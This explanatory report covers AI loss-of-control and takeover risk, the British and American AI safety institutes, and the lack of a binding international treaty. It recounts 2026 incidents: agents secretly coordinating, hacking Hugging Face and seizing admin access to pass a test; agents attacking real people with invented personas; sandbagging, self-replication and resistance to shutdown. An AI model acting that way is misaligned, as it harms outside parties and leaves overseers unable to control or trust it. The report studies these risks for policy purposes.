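# National AI safety efforts and the missing international framework against AI takeover

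## What is AI takeover, and what would a framework against it need?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence systems gain decisive power over human affairs against people's will, and people cannot reverse it. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised this worry in the early decades of computing, but governments took it up much later. Since 2023, most advanced countries have set up public bodies to study frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These countries have also held summits, run joint tests and signed declarations, but no agreement yet binds the leading AI powers to limits that anyone can check or enforce.

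### Takeover, loss of control and misalignment

Officials usually write "loss of control" rather than "takeover". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation where general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. More than 30 countries and international bodies nominated experts to advise on the report, so its definition is about as close to an agreed one as exists. Takeover is the extreme form of loss of control. A system that had copied itself to rented servers where nobody could find it would be out of control, but it would have taken over only if it, perhaps with others like it, could then decide matters that people used to decide.

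Other official definitions differ, which would be a problem for anyone drafting a treaty. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research group Apollo Research, compared several. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves open the chance that control could be regained, while the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, refers to "no clear path to regaining control". The definition in a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that ignores a request to keep its answer short.

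Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead. "Deviation" covers harm too small to count as a national-level event in US government risk planning. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. Takeover does not fit this scale well, because people might survive one but have no say in what happens afterwards. Stix and colleagues leave that kind of disempowerment out of their study as too uncertain.

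A misaligned system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Misalignment is a property of the system, which distinguishes it from loss of control, an event. Much misalignment is trivial, and a misaligned system with little ability or access can do little harm. Misalignment matters here because it is the most commonly suspected cause of a loss of control.

In misuse, unlike takeover, the AI does what its user wants and the user intends harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice or a group seeks a model's help with a pathogen. *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Goldstein's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, similarly distinguishes malevolent people with new tools from models that "go rogue". An ordinary malfunction, such as a model inventing a reference or an agent losing track of a long task, involves no conflicting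 goal. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside such reliability failures, but they reserve the term "loss of control" for far more capable systems that work against oversight.

These distinctions are not sharp. Someone could instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or from a belief that people should not control AI. An attacker can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. Stix and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned system might cause a loss of control if it malfunctioned badly enough in a sensitive enough place. Loss of control can also be slow, in a form Bengio and colleagues call passive, where people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. "Takeover" normally refers to the active kind, in which the systems themselves undermine control.

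### The route that concerns governments

An active loss of control requires four things: a capable agent, a goal its makers did not intend, the means to act on that goal, and a failure by the people in charge to notice or stop it. Bengio and colleagues use three conditions (capability, propensity and deployment environment) and count evading oversight as a capability. Listing the human failure separately is useful here because governments can act to prevent it.

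An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. To escape control, it would need abilities beyond skill at its task. Bengio and colleagues list several, including deception, persuasion, inferring what people believe, recognising its own circumstances (for instance, that it is in a test) and keeping copies of itself running. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet work alone for as long as such an escape would require, though the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That judgement soon looked dated. AI systems broke into real computers during tests in a series of incidents over the following months, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and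 are getting harder to measure*, by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Unintended goals can arise without malice. Developers shape a model's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour in training, and the model may not learn the goals they intended. Sometimes the reward is a poor measure of what they want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. In other cases the reward is sound but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

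An agent that runs to the wrong end of a game level threatens nobody, but a system with a skewed goal could come into conflict with people over control, because it cannot finish a task once someone has switched it off. Staying switched on and keeping people from interfering help with almost any goal, and a good enough planner might work this out without being trained to.

People mostly give AI systems the means themselves. Bengio and colleagues point to how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid, a bank, a cloud provider), what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that manages cloud servers has much more opportunity to copy itself than a customer-service chatbot, which has little, and companies have commercial reasons to grant that access.

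Next, overseers fail to notice or stop it. They may miss the problem because models increasingly recognise tests and can behave differently in them. They may see it but be unable to act because copies are already running elsewhere, or they may put off acting because a shutdown would cost too much. Stix and colleagues call the point at which AI systems have, or could get, enough capability and access that a single trigger would suffice a "state of vulnerability", and they think society will very likely face such a threat at some point. Their argument is theoretical, gives no probabilities, and assumes that economic and strategic pressure will keep pushing AI into high-stakes work.

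Sceptics generally deny one of the steps. Some think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The first position has become harder to defend as AI systems have become more capable. The second depends on effective oversight, and so partly on what governments and companies choose to do.

### Why one country cannot settle it alone

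An AI agent with an internet connection can act on computers in any country, and its developer's government has no authority over most of the machines it might reach. If a trained model is stolen or openly released, its file can also cross a border in a few hours. Even a country with no AI industry is exposed to what companies in other countries build.

Rivalry between states is the other half of the problem. If one state forbids its companies to build a certain kind of system and a competitor does not, the first state loses whatever advantage the system brings and still faces much of the danger. How bad this is depends on how likely governments think a takeover is. If they think it unlikely, each does best by pressing ahead whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If they think it likely, winning the race is worth little, and each would gladly hold back if it could be sure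 that the other was doing the same. A way of checking would go far toward giving them that assurance. Goldstein makes a similar point when he recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union found ways to contain nuclear risk despite a fierce rivalry, though he doubts that Washington will act soon and wants AI companies to take the lead.

### From declarations to treaties

A declaration is a statement of shared views or intentions. Governments issued one, the Bletchley Declaration, at the first AI safety summit in 2023, and a government that ignores it breaks no law. A voluntary commitment is a promise that its maker can rewrite or drop. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated their plans for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025, and most such measures remain voluntary. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds those under that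 legislature's authority. California's Senate Bill 53 is a statute, despite its name, and requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control. The Hawley–Blumenthal text was still a bill when Stix and colleagues described it, and a bill binds nobody until it passes.

A country's statutes mostly apply only within its borders. States bind one another by treaty, and a treaty takes effect in stages. A government that signs a treaty signals that it intends to join, but until it ratifies, it has little more than a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It formally accepts the treaty's obligations by ratifying, usually after domestic approval. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and binds only those that have ratified or acceded (joined without having signed first).

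The gaps between these stages can be long. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. According to the Arms Control Association's list, Afghanistan signed in January 1993 but did not ratify until September 2003, more than six years after the treaty took effect. Israel has signed but not ratified. South Sudan wrote in 2023 that its cabinet had approved accession and that the matter had gone to the legislature, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the treaty (OPCW, 2023), but it had still not joined two years later.

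### Two meanings of "ethical constraint"

People who call for enforceable ethical constraints on AI may mean broad principles, such as fairness, respect for human dignity and human oversight. They may also mean fixed limits on what anyone may build, such as requiring a licence to train a model above a certain size, or on what a system may do, such as banning systems that copy themselves to outside servers. Model size is usually measured for this purpose by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

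Principles can be enforced. Domestic courts apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day, helped by their authority over both parties and by earlier cases. States seldom have such a court between them, and a government accused of breaching a principle can reply that it interprets the principle differently. A numerical threshold leaves less room for such disputes, but it can be set at the wrong level. Bengio and colleagues write that it remains difficult to say at what point a model becomes likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be compulsory. Whether it takes the form of a principle or a number, a rule about what AI may do is in practice a duty on the company that builds or runs it and, under a treaty, a duty on the state to make that company comply.

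### Five tests, and a treaty to try them on

Five questions separate an agreement that could restrain AI developers from one that records good intentions.

1. Does it set a defined limit, specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a party has crossed it?
2. Does it bind states, so that crossing the limit breaks the law?
3. Does it cover the leading developers, meaning the countries and companies able to build the most dangerous systems?
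4. Does it provide verification, a means by which one party can check that another is keeping the agreement?
5. Does it attach consequences to a breach?

The Chemical Weapons Convention does well on the first two. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they hold. Many toxic chemicals also have lawful uses, as AI does, so the treaty lists particular chemicals and has inspectors check that they are used only for permitted purposes. Each member must also pass national laws that extend the ban to private firms and individuals.

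The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly complete coverage, with 193 member states. OPCW (2025) listed North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan as having neither signed nor joined, and Israel as having signed but not ratified. Even this coverage may not be enough, since the OPCW maintains that the world lives under the threat of chemical weapons as long as any country might possess them.

A new member has 30 days to declare what it holds, and inspectors work from that declaration. Any member that doubts another can also request a surprise inspection "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention*, OPCW's summary of the treaty. Few arms control agreements go so far, but Syria still evaded the treaty's checks. It joined in 2013, under pressure from Russia and the United States and the threat of air strikes, and by 2014 inspectors had verified the destruction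 of its declared stockpile. However, it had not declared everything, and *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons.

Article XII of the treaty sets out the penalties. The member states may suspend an offender's rights under the treaty, may recommend collective measures to one another, and in grave cases must bring the matter to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. Much of this is discretionary, and Russia, Assad's ally, holds a veto in the Security Council. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complained that the treaty has few means of enforcement and that some members were unwilling to challenge Moscow (FDD, 2021). The members did suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021. Syrians overthrew Assad in December 2024, and in July 2026 the members restored the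 rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, 2026).

Syria lost its vote in The Hague seven years after inspectors had finished with its declared chemical stockpile, a minor penalty for a government fighting to survive. Inspectors can still destroy a hidden chemical arsenal if it is found later. People cannot, by definition, reverse an AI takeover, so an agreement against one would need a way to catch a breach while there was still time to stop it.

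## What have government-backed studies found about losing control of AI?

How long people would have to catch a breach depends on how close AI systems already are to escaping control. Governments have backed several studies of this question, some reviewing published research and others testing models directly. The break-ins by AI systems in the summer of 2026 then gave investigators much better evidence and made some conclusions outdated when they were only a few months old.

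### A review of the science

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, chairs the report. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. Bengio and his colleagues had full discretion over the text but ran no tests of their own. Their remit did not include recommending policies, which probably made it easier for governments with opposing policies to support the work.

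In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing AI systems still lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control, and they reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely this is to happen. Some thought the scenario implausible, while others thought it likely enough to take seriously because the harm could be so great. Much of this disagreement is about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave, and where people will use them, so tests of today's models can only partly resolve it.

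Bengio was blunter in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), where he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and cited early signs of deception and cheating. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises a session later that month in which he pointed to a newer risk from agents that run for long periods, hold login credentials, use the internet and interact with one another. By July, agents at OpenAI had done all of these things in a single incident.

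### What the UK institute measured

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, covers two years of the institute's own tests on more than 30 models. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they succeeded more than 40% of the time.

AISI also tested self-replication, the ability of a model to set up working copies of itself on other machines. The tasks included passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 such tasks, the best model in early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

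AISI measured that 60% on simplified tasks, whereas in the real world a model would have to complete every stage in turn without anyone noticing. If there were four stages and a model had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The real success rate was probably lower, because the models did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

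A model could also hide its abilities by underperforming in tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models could do this when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models doing it unprompted and found none, although a few models had noticed they were being tested and acted differently. AISI acknowledged that the search could catch only models that wrote down their intention to underperform. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers announced that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but this was no longer true by the end of July 2026.

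AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the eight months AISI had estimated the previous November. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, every time, so AISI no longer had tasks hard enough to measure it. It also completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other, though nobody was defending those networks.

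These figures concern what models can do if asked. AISI has also looked at what they do without being asked. In July 2026 AISI (2026) reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.) In December AISI reported that models are becoming harder to monitor, a prospect it had explored in May with the help of 25 expert interviews, in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

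### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case began inside OpenAI, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from the company's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May 2026 OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training tasks, the agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another. On 12 May one agent left a note in a shared internal software service, asking others for a missing file. Over the following weeks, agents began using the service as a message board, and some reached the internet.

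On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic took the service down. Security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, though the managers in charge of the repair did not know the board existed. OpenAI then restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were online again.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that appeared on the message board. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and some searched for answers in other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Over several days they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

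One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but weighed that against its goal of finding a solution. Most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grading software would accept, but they carried on for days with no gain in score because they had read online that a correct answer might not be enough.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an outside review found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

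### What the UN panel concluded, and what its critics say

In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a new UN body of 40 experts, published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the incident. The panel used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an outside investigation and earlier research. It found that greater ability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and conceal what it does. It made no recommendations. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, so where its findings agree with those of the International AI Safety Report, the two sources are not fully independent.

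In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for its brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's abilities. Its more serious conclusion was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide the fact. The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, and that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

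Whether the incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. The panel uses the term for a situation in which people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. OpenAI's staff arguably could not do so reliably for several weeks. Bengio and colleagues used a stricter definition in February, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The incident does not meet that definition, since OpenAI began shutting down the runs soon after its staff understood what was happening.

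The panel's evidence has gaps, mainly because OpenAI controlled access to it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) carried out the outside review for METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, and reported it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and looked at events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower window, starting on 7 July. OpenAI could redact their text, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their review did not cover May, when the message board began, or the final week, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. For someone worried about takeover, that week may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face, because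 a developer that loses control of its own computers may also lose the means to shut its models down.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make the sharpest criticism of the brief, that it misdiagnoses what happened. They argue that the system did not fail, because harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI giving agents a fixed goal, leaving them no legitimate way to reach it and enforcing few rules. In their view, the panel presents a company's negligence as a technical mystery, and existing liability law already gives governments grounds to act. They also object to the brief's language. The panel states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, yet elsewhere it compares the agents' reasoning to a pattern from human psychology and describes agents as willingly making a "sacrifice"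 for their group. They say that an agent's written reasoning is only plausible text, not evidence of intention.

They are right that the written reasoning is weak evidence of what an agent "knew", and the panel's claim that agents knowingly broke instructions depends heavily on it. But there is separate evidence for the break-ins, which left traces on real servers. Misalignment also does not require a mind. OpenAI did not intend its agents to pass the test by whatever means they could find, and that is enough to call them misaligned, whoever is to blame. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded it. This suggests training was part of the cause, alongside poor security, which matters for policy because a careful company could avoid the problem without new rules if negligence were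 the whole explanation.

### Incidents at other organisations

A week after OpenAI disclosed its role, AISI had an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

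No agent broke out of a closed system. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, but agents misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were sound. AISI had never told them not to target real people, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. It found no resulting harm, and it could not say for certain when, or whether, the agents treated their targets as real. Still, it called this the first time it had seen such risks "manifest this clearly" in the real world without specific prompting.

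Anthropic described four similar cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It called the behaviour misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt to conceal it. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had done the same to three companies.

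News coverage often called all of these incidents escapes. So does the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), a partly AI-written incident database entry that does not represent the organisation's official views. The entry also records that the state of Alabama opened an investigation. "Escape" fits the OpenAI case, where agents got past restrictions. In the Anthropic and AISI cases, people had left a way out open, by mistake or on purpose, so these cases are much better evidence of how agents behaved once outside than of whether they could have broken out.

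The incidents are also similar to one another, which limits how far anyone can generalise from them. In the cases with detailed public accounts, someone had set the models a hacking task, often a very hard one, and the models usually had weaker safeguards than the public versions. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else does, so a problem confined to tests and internal use would still affect the most capable systems.

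### Do more reports mean more incidents?

The Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds, tries to count cases in ordinary use. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June, and more than 1,600 so far that year, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). In some reported cases, AI systems allegedly posed as the person in charge of them or copied a user's writing style to grant themselves permission. Most incidents did no significant harm, but the researchers saw a growing share with more serious signs of deception.

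The observatory relies on what people post publicly on X, so its figures depend on how many people use AI agents, how many of them post about it, and how interested they are in the subject. More people using agents would produce more reports even if each agent behaved as before. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July probably also prompted users to report things they would have ignored in June. June also seems to have had fewer reports than usual, so part of the doubling may be a rebound. If July's total was a little over 300, June's was above 150, which is below the average of at least 200 a month that the yearly total implies.

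The count also misses many incidents. Nobody outside OpenAI could have posted about the message board in May, and companies that run agents on their own systems have little reason to publicise their failures. The July figure is decent evidence that people are running into this behaviour more often, but little evidence of whether a given agent has become more likely to misbehave. Measuring that would require knowing how many agents were running and for how long. The News International reports that the observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, which would make the numbers far more useful.

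### Which steps people have seen

All four conditions for an active loss of control were present at OpenAI in the summer of 2026: ability, an unintended goal, access and human failure.

The human failure is unusually well documented. One OpenAI team saw the message board and forbidden internet use in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. Testing continued until 19 July, apart from a short break for repairs early that month. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents.

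The unintended goal, however, was only to pass a test, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents had plans beyond it. Some early evidence does suggest that agents will seek power as a means to other goals. Some of OpenAI's agents set aside their own tasks to gather access and credentials for the group's general use. The UN panel's preliminary July report also found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw (2026). Neither finding shows an agent pursuing power over months, or for a purpose that outlasts its task.

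There is also no public record of an agent that kept running out of its operator's reach. When AISI's staff saw what was happening, they ended every run within an hour. OpenAI's agents did recover from the clean-up in early July, but only because the company had restarted the tests. It is still an inference from rising test scores that an agent could copy itself to machines nobody can find, survive there while people hunt for it, and gain power that they could not take back. In AISI's 2025 tests, models were weakest at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running, but those results are more than a year old, and other abilities have grown quickly since.

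This inference has some support. AISI wrote that in several of its own cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert person, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The known cases are also only the ones that somebody caught, and AISI has been reviewing its past tests for any it missed.

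## What do the British and American governments test, and what can they compel?

When AI agents in a British government test began attacking real people and organisations, AISI's staff could end the runs because they were conducting the test themselves. They have no power to end a company's runs. The US government has more leverage because most leading Western developers are American. In June 2026 it used a law meant for controlling exports to make one of these developers withdraw two models within hours, but it relies on developers' promises for almost everything else.

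### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and relaunched it that November as the AI Safety Institute. Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers wanted it to focus on dangers such as cyber-attacks and AI that helps people develop chemical or biological weapons, and to leave bias and freedom of speech to others. The institute kept working on the risk of people losing control of AI.

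The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not an independent regulator. It has more than 100 technical staff, including people who held senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its budget was about £66 million a year in 2025. Its staff test models and work on alignment, control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) and safeguards against misuse. The institute also gives grants to outside researchers and shares its findings with allied governments.

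AISI gets early access to models by agreement with the companies. Its research agreement with Google DeepMind, for example, is a memorandum of understanding, which records intentions but normally creates no legal duty. Companies have reasons to cooperate, because AISI's testers are skilled and can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, and because a company that has let a government examine its model is in a better position if something later goes wrong. But cooperation has been uneven. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet given the institute early access to their newest models, five months after companies agreed at the Bletchley summit that governments should test such models.

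### How a pre-release evaluation works

An evaluation starts when a developer gives testers access to a nearly finished model, usually through an interface like the one its customers use, so the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer may also supply a version without misuse filters. Otherwise, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens would hide how much information the model can give about them. Testers usually have a few days to a few weeks.

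When the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they chose four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Some tests are sets of questions that a computer can mark. In others, the model works as an agent on a long task in a sealed environment, or specialists probe it by hand. Testers usually give older models the same tasks, because a score is hard to interpret without a comparison.

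Much of the testing effort can go into finding weak safeguards. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). They looked mainly for a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, but did not find one.

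Testers report to the developer first, which gives it a chance to fix what they found. The public may see the results in a report by AISI, in a paragraph of the document the developer publishes with the model, or not at all. The developer then decides whether to release the model, change it or wait. AISI sets no pass mark and issues no certificate, so a company that released a model against AISI's advice would break no British rule on frontier AI.

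This procedure begins when a company plans a release, which leaves a gap that matters a great deal for takeover. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on research models that OpenAI did not plan to release, so even a flawless pre-release testing system would have given testers no reason to examine them.

### The British law that did not arrive

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the plan in vaguer terms. Ministers later indicated that the law would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and give the institute more independence. They then delayed the bill several times, reportedly in part to keep British policy in line with Washington's, and had not introduced it by the end of 2025.

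Without such a law, AISI cannot demand access to a model, make a company run a particular test, delay a release or fine anyone. Passing one would have limited effect, because most of the companies concerned train their models in the United States. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling AI in Britain, but it could not easily stop an American training run. Google DeepMind, based in London, is the main exception.

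### The American institute and its narrower job

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards but has little power to enforce them. The institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

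CAISI continued testing models, and in May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate those from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Together with the earlier agreements, these covered most of the leading American developers.

A month later the White House gave the central role to other agencies. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified process to measure how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

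The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) adds that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments until the government had implemented the order. The Standing is a little-known site and its report needs confirming, but such an instruction would fit the move to classified testing.

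Under the order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. These partners get the model before the public so that they can strengthen their defences. Developers can decline to give the government access, and the order does not allow its testing provisions to be read as authority for compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

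Because hacking is the only ability measured, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at deceiving its overseers would not count as covered. Hacking ability does bear on takeover, since an agent that can break into computers has more machines it can run on, but measuring it doesn't show what the model tends to do. The order's instructions to prosecutors have a similar limitation. They concern people who use AI to break into computers, and the main federal hacking law generally requires intent, so a company whose agents break in against its wishes would be much harder to prosecute.

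### How Washington took two models offline

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order based on voluntary cooperation, the administration sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5, the more capable hacking model, only to vetted organisations. Fable 5, then a few days old, was a safeguarded version of Mythos 5 for general use. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers.

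A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter did not explain the danger. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) traces the government's concern to a report by Amazon, whose researchers claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify exploitable software flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen involved a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which side was right. The worry was about misuse by people, and nobody alleged that Fable 5 had escaped anyone's control.

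The US Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company, privately, that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but that the breadth of the Anthropic letter was unprecedented.

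The letter's legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, whereas the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The larger problem is that using Fable 5 may not count as an export. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on huge numbers of its answers, a method called distillation. That is a real concern, but export rules do not usually treat the mere possibility of copying as a release.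 A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the letter a week later, so the courts may never settle whether such access is an export.

By then the government had let about 100 organisations resume using Mythos 5. The ban had cut off the NSA, among other users. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. After talking to officials, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners. It released GPT-5.6 on 9 July and said it did not want government reviews of access to become the long-term default.

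The US government can therefore force a commercial model off the market in an evening, and a threat of that kind can slow down other companies too. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor feels less free to refuse voluntary testing. However, the power is poorly suited to preventing an AI takeover because it works by cutting off foreigners. This severely harms a product with customers around the world, but has much less effect on a model that a company uses only internally. A similar letter to OpenAI in May could have shut its foreign staff out of the research models, but its American staff could have kept running them.

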